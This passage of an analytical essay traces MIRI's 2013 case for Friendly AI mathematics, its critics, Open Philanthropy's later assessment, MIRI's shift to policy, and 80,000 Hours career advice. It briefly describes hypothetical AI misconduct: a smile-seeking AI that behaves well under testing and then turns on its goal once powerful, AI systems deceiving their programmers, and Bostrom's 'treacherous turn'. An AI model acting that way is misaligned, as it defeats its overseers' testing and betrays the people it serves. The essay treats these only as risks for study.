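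A commenter on the draft doubted that this was the right idealization. The commenter said one could also model a self-improving AI as the Chinese economy, or as a chess program that adjusts its own weights, and that there might be 10 billion other models about as likely to be relevant. The commenter thought that spreading rationality and concern for global welfare would reduce AI risk more cheaply, and that researchers could design safety measures once they knew what AGI would look like. Yudkowsky answered that a formal model lets people say exactly what it fails to do, as AIXI had, and that he would consider it significant progress to get a list of five important properties his model lacked.

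The chess analogy works only if a real self-improving AI resembles an agent that proves things about its successors, the way Deep Blue resembles an ideal chess player. Yudkowsky said he couldn't be certain of this. The commenter's figure of 10 billion models is surely an exaggeration, since many of them would share the same difficulties, but nobody in the exchange gave a reason to think the research was likely to be relevant.

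### The argument with Karnofsky, Steinhardt and Amodei

In the October conversation, Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky defended MIRI's strategy to three sympathetic critics. Holden Karnofsky was co-CEO of GiveWell, Jacob Steinhardt was a graduate student in computer science at Stanford, and Dario Amodei was a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics there who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic.

Steinhardt was not sure that mathematicians had the best skills for the job. In the summary of disagreements that MIRI (2014) published with the transcript, he also says that logical approaches are unlikely to scale up to human-level AI, and that statistical ones can be very robust. Yudkowsky agreed that logic described the outside world badly. He wanted to prove things about how the AI reasons, including how it handles probabilities, and he was happy to use ordinary machine learning for tasks such as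 vision. He worried about relying on tests of good behavior for the parts of the system that control its goals and how it rewrites itself.

His example was an AI that seeks smiles. As long as it can get smiles only by making people happy, it looks benevolent in 10,000 tests. Once it is powerful enough to produce smiles directly, it covers everything with smiley faces. The programmers could not learn this from the tests, because a superintelligence acts in different circumstances.

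Steinhardt and Amodei found such an AI implausibly brittle. Steinhardt argued that anything unable to cope with changing circumstances will fail long before it becomes superintelligent. Yudkowsky replied that the AI would understand the difference between smiles and happiness perfectly well, and that the programmers would have made the mistake. An AI with false beliefs can correct them when its predictions fail, but nothing similar corrects goals that its makers didn't intend. This is a good answer to the charge of brittleness, but it doesn't show that formal mathematics is the best way to find out what an AI's goals are. Yudkowsky himself said that the problem might be easier than he expected if AI systems turned out to be easy to inspect.

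Karnofsky thought Friendly AI was so hard that everyone should wait for much better tools before attempting it, and that researchers who could experiment on advanced AI would do better than those working from pure theory in 2013. He also thought the problem was too big for a team Yudkowsky had trained himself, and wanted it to become a large academic field, like string theory. Yudkowsky replied that by the time much better tools existed, there might be no time left to use them, and that an AI able to help with these problems might not be safe.

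Steinhardt had assumed that MIRI considered the Löbian obstacle a difficulty any safe AI would have to overcome. Yudkowsky said that it was "not a big obstacle to AI", and that the eventual theory might avoid it. He valued it because it was a precise problem about self-reference that other people could work on, and such problems were extremely hard to find. Steinhardt was much more excited about how an AI could learn what it ought to value. Yudkowsky agreed that there were open problems of that kind but had none as precise to offer.

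The disagreement was partly about how much preparation a problem needed before academics could take it up. Steinhardt and Amodei thought a description in plain English was enough, because academics know how to formalize a problem once they understand it. Yudkowsky thought MIRI would have to do 50% to 80% of the work first. If he was right, it made sense to start with a precise problem of doubtful importance. But then the choice of problem was weak evidence of what an AI would need, and a donor could easily have missed this.

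### Open Philanthropy's assessment

Four years later Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that grew out of GiveWell, tried to judge this research in detail. By then MIRI called it highly reliable agent design. Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* divides it into realistic world-models, decision theory, logical uncertainty (how to assign probabilities to mathematical claims not yet proved or refuted) and Vingean reflection (how an agent can trust a smarter successor).

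Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, wrote the assessment in 2017. MIRI's 2013 strategy post had listed his own papers as examples of Friendly AI mathematics, so he was hardly hostile to the approach. He and his colleagues had spent more than 100 hours trying to write down the case for the research. The version he found most compelling was that people designing an AI without a satisfying account of how it should reason will make many mistakes, and even small ones could be catastrophic.

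Dewey put the probability that the work would apply to advanced AI at about 25%. He knew of no case of anyone using a complete mathematical description of ideal reasoning to predict or fix a problem in a real AI system. AIXI was the nearest thing to such a description. Two accomplished researchers told him it had inspired them, but he thought this was a much weaker benefit than the one MIRI hoped for.

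He also gave weight to the opinions of other researchers. In 2016 Open Philanthropy had asked seven computer science professors and a graduate student to review MIRI papers, and had its own technical advisors assess the work. Some reviewers found one of the papers novel and impressive, but overall the reviews suggested that the research had little potential to reduce risk compared with other technical work. Open Philanthropy called this conclusion particularly tentative. Academics might have undervalued MIRI because it wrote and worked so differently from them. Dewey thought this had happened to its work on decision theory, which he considered a significant step forward even though few philosophers had taken it up. He doubted that the same thing explained the computer scientists' reaction, because their reviews were thoughtful and they were more interested in other topics MIRI had proposed.

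Taking both concerns together, Dewey put the chance that mature work of this kind would significantly help at about 20% if there were little other alignment research, and about 10% after allowing for that research. His preferred alternative was to train AI systems to reason in ways that match human examples or win human approval, and to consult people when the systems are unsure. He thought this suited existing AI much better, and that an AI would need only a rough idea of what people want to avoid the worst mistakes. But he admitted that his arguments were loose and that researchers had done little work on the approach.

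Nate Soares had studied to get into a workshop in 2013 and was running MIRI by 2017. He accepted most of Dewey's summary of the case but denied that an AGI would have to be literally proven safe. He wrote that a serious flaw would most likely keep the system from working at all. The danger was that some early choices look minor but are very hard to reverse, such as the 1970s decision about how the C programming language marks the end of a piece of text, which still causes security holes. He expected basic theory to help with many kinds of failure at once, as probability theory helps in machine learning. When Dewey asked which failures he had in mind, MIRI listed, among others, systems that deceive their programmers and goals that match what people want only until the system becomes more capable. MIRI added that there was usually no simple link between one open problem and one kind of failure.

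This makes the program hard to test. A theory can be broadly useful without preventing any particular failure, but then an outsider has little to go on except its supporters' judgment. Dewey gave that judgment some weight. He thought it would be wrong to put only a 1% chance on MIRI being closer to the truth than he was, given its early and serious work on AI risk.

He therefore wanted Open Philanthropy to support some of the research even at 10%. Hardly anyone else would fund it, so a grant could make a real difference if the work turned out to matter, and unlike most AI safety research it was ready to use more money. But he thought other research would bring more people into the field. He judged MIRI's existing size about right and was ambivalent about paying for it to grow. This is a sensible position for a large funder that can support several approaches at once, but it is much less favorable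 to Muehlhauser's fourth step, which requires Friendly AI research to be the most promising approach and not just one worth funding.

### MIRI changes course

MIRI had by then begun to shift its main effort elsewhere. From 2017 to 2020 it focused on new alignment research that involved much more engineering, and in December 2020 Soares wrote that this push had "largely failed". In a 2024 strategy update, MIRI announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. Its main aim was an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI.

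This nearly reverses the April 2013 decision to do less outreach and more mathematics. MIRI did not say that the mathematics had been a mistake, and it kept its team for this work the same size in 2021 and 2022, without trying to expand it. But it thought the whole field, including MIRI, had made little progress compared with what was needed, and that technical work was very unlikely to succeed in time. It had also found the public and policymakers more receptive than it expected. One staff member disagreed, arguing that MIRI still had a greater comparative advantage in research and should do more experimental work and help develop safety standards.

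A shortage of time explains much of the change. Muehlhauser had warned that the mathematics might take several decades. In a poll of most MIRI researchers in the fall of 2023, the median forecast for AGI was nine years. If the research needs 30 years and only nine remain, it was right to start early, but 2013 was too late. A donor who had known this in 2013 would have had a better reason to fund the outreach MIRI was cutting back.

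The kind of AI that was built also matters. GPT-4, one of the models whose abilities surprised MIRI, is a neural network that learned from human writing and then from human ratings of its answers. It is much closer to the systems Dewey had in mind than to an agent that proves theorems about its successor. That doesn't settle whether such training is enough, because good behavior in training may still fail to carry over to new circumstances, as Yudkowsky warned in 2013. In 2024 MIRI still thought that most alignment research avoided the central difficulties.

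### What became of the theory

Researchers have kept working on the problems that the tiling paper left open. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, study agents that maximize expected utility instead of proving their actions safe. Stuart Armstrong had pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, but he did not show that such agents would trust their successors. *Understanding Trust* defines trust as not wanting to modify the other agent when given the chance.

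They study agents that choose whatever they would have wanted to commit to before learning which situation they were in. One version chooses a complete plan for every situation at once. If only outward behavior affects how well things go, then any plan that involves self-rewriting can be matched by an equally good plan that doesn't, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. The proof is short, but it relies on the agent deciding everything in advance, so that it never has to trust a later self whose choices it can't predict. A realistic AI cannot decide everything in advance.

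A more realistic version chooses one action at a time and can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent must press a red or a green button twice, and forgets its first choice before making the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing for a mixture. If it expects its other self to press red, it will press red too, and get $5 instead of $10. Demski and colleagues prove that this version has no strict preference for rewriting itself by assuming that such failures never happen, but they call this "a bold and unjustifiable assumption" and look for weaker ones. They describe their results as sketches and say that theorems of this kind are far from offering significant practical advice.

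Löb's theorem also has a more encouraging use. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) studies programs that can read each other's code before deciding whether to cooperate. One of them cooperates only if it finds a sufficiently short proof that the other will. Two copies of this program will cooperate if they can search far enough, even though each seems to be waiting for the other, because a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length shows that both will find the proof. This could matter if AI systems come to deal with one another by inspecting code, but it is a different problem from giving an AI good goals.

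AI systems can now prove new theorems, which weakens the case for recruiting people mainly to do that. The rest of MIRI's case is less affected. Yudkowsky estimated that stating the Löbian obstacle precisely had been perhaps half the work, and someone still has to judge whether a precisely stated problem is relevant to a real AI. Muehlhauser also hoped that people who came for the mathematics would stay to think about strategy, and they still could. Karnofsky's advice to wait for better tools now looks wiser than it did in 2013, at least for the proofs. But if MIRI's researchers are right, people who waited have only a few years to use those tools.

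## How was the post received, and did it shape later career advice?

The post seems to have drawn little public response. It had no thread of its own on LessWrong in the week after it appeared, though people there readily argued about MIRI's work. A thread Yudkowsky started the day after the post, on the tiling paper, has 259 comments, and one he started a week after that, on whether slower economic growth would be better for Friendly AI, has 175. Some of the people best placed to object may already have done so in private. At the end of the post, Muehlhauser thanks Beckstead, Shulman, Yudkowsky and Jonah Sinick, who wrote about effective altruism on LessWrong, for their feedback.

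In its next newsletter, MIRI described the post as a "bare-bones" argument that it and others could elaborate and criticize. The newsletter opened with a letter in which Muehlhauser cited the post and then asked for donations, which other donors would match up to a total of $200,000.

Wildeford's criticism of unproven causes came out the same summer, but it doesn't read like a reply. Wildeford summarizes MIRI's case as a story in which AIs build smarter and smarter AIs, and asks whether paying MIRI to write more papers would prevent a disaster. This question is close to Muehlhauser's doubt about step 4, but Wildeford's summary doesn't include the five steps.

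Muehlhauser had promised later posts on the potential defeaters. These do not seem to have appeared, though he and other effective altruists discussed the defeaters elsewhere. The July interview with Beckstead covered the moral assumptions, and the October conversation between MIRI and Karnofsky, Steinhardt and Amodei covered whether MIRI's research was useful. Karnofsky returned to the subject in *Conversation between Luke Muehlhauser, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Holden Karnofsky, about existential risk* (2014). He said he was interested in the wider category of global catastrophic risks, which includes worldwide disasters short of extinction, and that this was the right thing to be interested in.

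Beckstead, who joined the discussion by email, says in *Conversation with Holden Karnofsky, Nick Beckstead, and Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2014) that the case for putting the long run first needs weaker moral premises than the others had assumed. For example, he did not think it required creating a life to be as good as saving one, or even a constant fraction as good. This is a useful reply to the first defeater, but someone who read only the post would not have known where to find it.

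Later references to the post are hard to find. Pablo Stafforini's online bibliography has an entry for Muehlhauser (2013), with an AI-written abstract. According to the abstract, the article proposes existential risk reduction as a global priority, but Muehlhauser explicitly said that this was not necessarily Beckstead's conclusion.

Gleiberman's critical history of the movement, *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of 'doing good'* (2023), also leaves the post out of a list where it would have fitted well. She analyzed 4,836 documents and argues that effective altruists presented themselves to the public as a movement against global poverty, while the movement's core members cared about AI and existential risk from the start. In a footnote giving early examples of this interest, she cites Beckstead's dissertation and a 2012 interview with Muehlhauser, but not the 2013 post.

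### Did 80,000 Hours take up the argument?

80,000 Hours now ranks AI above every other problem in its career advice, but its interest in AI predates Muehlhauser's post. The interview Gleiberman cites, 80,000 Hours' *High impact interview 1* (2012), took place 17 months earlier. In it, Muehlhauser already said that AI could be one of the first technologies to threaten humanity's existence, and that getting it right could prevent the other existential risks. That April, 80,000 Hours also publicized the institute's search for remote researchers. These pages support Gleiberman's claim that the interest in AI, which she describes as "hidden in plain sight", came early. But both were on a public website, which makes it harder to believe that anyone was trying to conceal it.

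80,000 Hours therefore heard much of the argument from Muehlhauser, but not first from the post. Wiblin (2017), in *Positively shaping the development of artificial intelligence*, an 80,000 Hours guide to the problem, writes that its staff first encountered the basic ideas even earlier, in 2009, and were skeptical.

In December 2015, 80,000 Hours summarized its review of careers in AI risk research in *How to pursue a career in research to lower the risks from superintelligent machines*. It deferred on the importance of the cause to Bostrom's book, a popular introduction on the blog Wait But Why, an investigation by GiveWell and a description by the Global Priorities Project. The summary does not mention the post. The people Wiblin lists as interviewed for the 2017 guide include Bostrom, Soares, Dewey and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, but not Muehlhauser.

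Wiblin also says in EA Global's *Nick Beckstead Fireside Chat* (2018) that effective altruists had moved toward existential risk since 2012, but that few new arguments had contributed to the shift. This is one person's recollection, but Wiblin was well placed to know, and it suggests that Muehlhauser's 2013 post explains little of the change.

There is better evidence that MIRI influenced 80,000 Hours through other people. 80,000 Hours relied on GiveWell's investigation, *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, which recommends Bostrom's book and the Wait But Why posts. Open Philanthropy's version adds that informal discussions with MIRI informed its staff's understanding. Muehlhauser and his colleagues commented on early drafts of Bostrom's book, and 80,000 Hours spoke to the head of MIRI for its 2015 review. Karnofsky argued in 2012 that people could build AI as a passive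 tool rather than an agent, but by 2017 he had changed his mind and represented one of the field's main funders.

Muehlhauser probably contributed to some of this, since he ran MIRI for most of the period. But similarities between the post and later advice are weak evidence that the post influenced it, because Muehlhauser and 80,000 Hours both drew on Bostrom, and people at both organizations knew Beckstead's ideas.

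### Money or people?

The advice changed a good deal. In the 2012 interview, Muehlhauser said that funding was his institute's main constraint and that jobs at organizations working on existential risk were hard to find. He said most skilled people could reduce the risk more by going into finance or software and donating. The exceptions were mathematicians good enough to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad or finish in the top ten of the Putnam, a North American contest for undergraduates. He imagined a team of "9 young John Conways", after the English mathematician, working with Yudkowsky, and thought it might cost as little as $5 million a year.

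By the end of 2015, 80,000 Hours was reporting that some organizations, especially those with strong academic ties, found it harder to find researchers they wanted than to raise money. It called this a recent development that could reverse. Elon Musk had given $10 million for AI safety research that January, when MIRI and FHI each had a budget of about $1 million a year. Two years later, Wiblin described a surplus of funding and a shortage of technical researchers.

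Christiano's 2013 view that people were scarcer than money had become the standard advice. Muehlhauser may still have been right to dispute it at the time, because he was describing the field before the large donors arrived. But someone who had followed his 2012 advice and spent several years building a career in finance would have been ready to donate just as donations became less useful.

The 2017 guide also estimated how neglected and how solvable the problem was, which the five-step argument had not done. Wiblin gave AI risk 15 points out of 16 for scale, 8 out of 12 for neglectedness and 4 out of 8 for solvability. The scores rest on a 1% to 10% chance of a serious catastrophe caused by AI within 100 years, spending of about $10 million a year, and a guess that doubling the effort would reduce the existing risk by around 1%.

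Those figures allow a rough estimate of what a career in the field was worth. Removing 1% of the risk would lower the chance of catastrophe by between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000. Wiblin thought fewer than 100 people were working on the problem, so 100 more would at least have doubled the effort. If those 100 shared the credit equally, each would have lowered the chance by between one in a million and one in 100,000. For a catastrophe that killed all 7.5 billion people then alive, that comes to between 7,500 and 75,000 lives per researcher, not counting future generations.

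At the $2,500 per life that Wildeford used for malaria nets, a donor would have to give almost $19 million to match the lower figure. But the guess about solvability is very uncertain. If it was 100 times too high, the lower figure falls to 75 lives, which a donor could match with $187,500. Many people in well-paid jobs could give that much over a career. So research looked better for someone who was good at it, but not by enough to rule out donating to something better understood.

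The shortage has since changed again. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research*, a career review first published in 2023, says jobs are hard to get because there are too few managers. An organization may have money and good applicants but still be unable to hire them if nobody experienced has time to supervise. This is bad news for new graduates, who may need several years of preparation, but makes people who can already lead a research team especially valuable.

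### Which skills did the field want?

In 2015, 80,000 Hours still wanted technical researchers who could do well in one of the top 20 graduate programs in computer science or mathematics. But it also saw room for economists, philosophers and historians in strategic research and forecasting. It warned that other academics did not yet respect the field much, but said that people who left would have good options in the technology industry.

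The 2023 review gives much more attention to programming and machine learning. It divides technical work into empirical research, such as experimenting on existing systems, and theoretical research, which is closer to what Muehlhauser had in mind. Strong software engineers could apply for some empirical jobs immediately, even without machine learning experience. As a rough test, a team at Google DeepMind suggested trying to reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours.

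80,000 Hours still thought people with a very strong background in mathematics or theoretical computer science would probably suit theoretical research, but it found fewer jobs there. It named the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano had founded, as the main non-profit offering such jobs. The center was open to hiring people without research experience if they had, for example, proved theorems or thought a lot about alignment.

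This is unsurprising given the doubts about MIRI's mathematics and the success of neural networks. In 2013 researchers had no powerful AI to experiment on, so there were few alternatives to theoretical work. Ten years later, engineers could test their ideas on working models.

80,000 Hours has since shifted its focus further toward AI and away from purely technical work. Longterm Wiki's *80,000 Hours* dates an explicit shift toward AGI to 2025. The organization's website index now begins with a guide to AI, ahead of the general career guide, and includes career reviews on AI policy in the US government, advocacy, security and building the field. In a 2026 summary of a podcast episode for the organization, Zershaaneh Qureshi writes that AI risk is not just an alignment problem for technical researchers, and compares what is coming to an industrial revolution at ten times the speed. The episode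 includes a plan for moving into the field within months.

Muehlhauser's list of alternatives to Friendly AI research has held up better than his ranking of that research. 80,000 Hours' current index covers most of them, with career reviews for AI policy and strategy research, forecasting, and effective altruism fieldbuilding, and a problem profile on improving individual reasoning. 80,000 Hours still includes technical safety research among the careers it recommends most strongly, but no longer treats it as mainly a job for exceptional mathematicians.

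The argument for starting early also appears in later career advice. Like Muehlhauser, Wiblin argues that some insights have to come one after another, but he relies much less on arguments about the distant future. He compares the work to buying fire insurance, which makes sense even if the house will probably never burn down. The estimated risk has also grown. In its 2022 profile, *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, 80,000 Hours put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within 100 years at around 10%, the top of the 2017 range for a "serious" catastrophe.

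### Muehlhauser after MIRI

Muehlhauser left MIRI in June 2015. MIRI wrote that he would work for the Open Philanthropy Project, looking for philanthropic opportunities in nutrition science and other areas, and cited his move as an example of effective altruists not being permanently attached to one cause. In 2017 he published a long report on consciousness and which beings matter morally for their own sake. He later returned to AI, leading Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on governance and policy.

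Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) cites two of Muehlhauser's later works, the consciousness report and *Treacherous turns in the wild*. "Treacherous turn" is Bostrom's term for when an AI behaves well while it is weak and stops once it is strong enough to get its way.

Muehlhauser's move from a mathematical institute to governance is weak evidence about his view of Friendly AI research. A person can think a field important and still be better suited to another part of it, and he was never one of MIRI's mathematicians. But governance is much closer than mathematics to the strategic research he had listed in 2013 as a possible rival to Friendly AI research, and as a grantmaker he could direct far more money than he had raised for MIRI.

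### A more crowded field

Muehlhauser's 2014 count of perhaps fewer than five full-time researchers was soon out of date. In 2017, Wiblin estimated that fewer than 100 people were working on AI safety and that global spending had risen from $3 million in 2015 to $9 million. 80,000 Hours estimated that about 300 people were doing technical work on existential risks from AI in 2022.

Comparing these counts overstates the growth somewhat, because their definitions differ. Muehlhauser counted only people working on a particular kind of problem, while the 2022 figure includes engineers running experiments at AI companies. But even a much stricter count would show a large increase.

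The 2022 figure is also out of date. According to Longterm Wiki, one training program, MATS, now takes more than 100 people a year, which is more than Wiblin thought were in the whole field in 2017. The wiki also lists over $10 million in funding for 80,000 Hours alone, mostly from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). The whole world spent about that much on AI safety in 2017.

The field is still small for the problem it is supposed to solve. Wiblin estimated in 2017 that people were spending over 100 times as much on making AI more powerful as on making it safe. But while one new researcher might have enlarged the field by a fifth in 2014, adding one to a field of 300 enlarges it by only a third of 1%. 80,000 Hours also describes the jobs as very competitive, so someone who gets one has often displaced another good applicant, and adds only what they do beyond what that applicant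 would have done.
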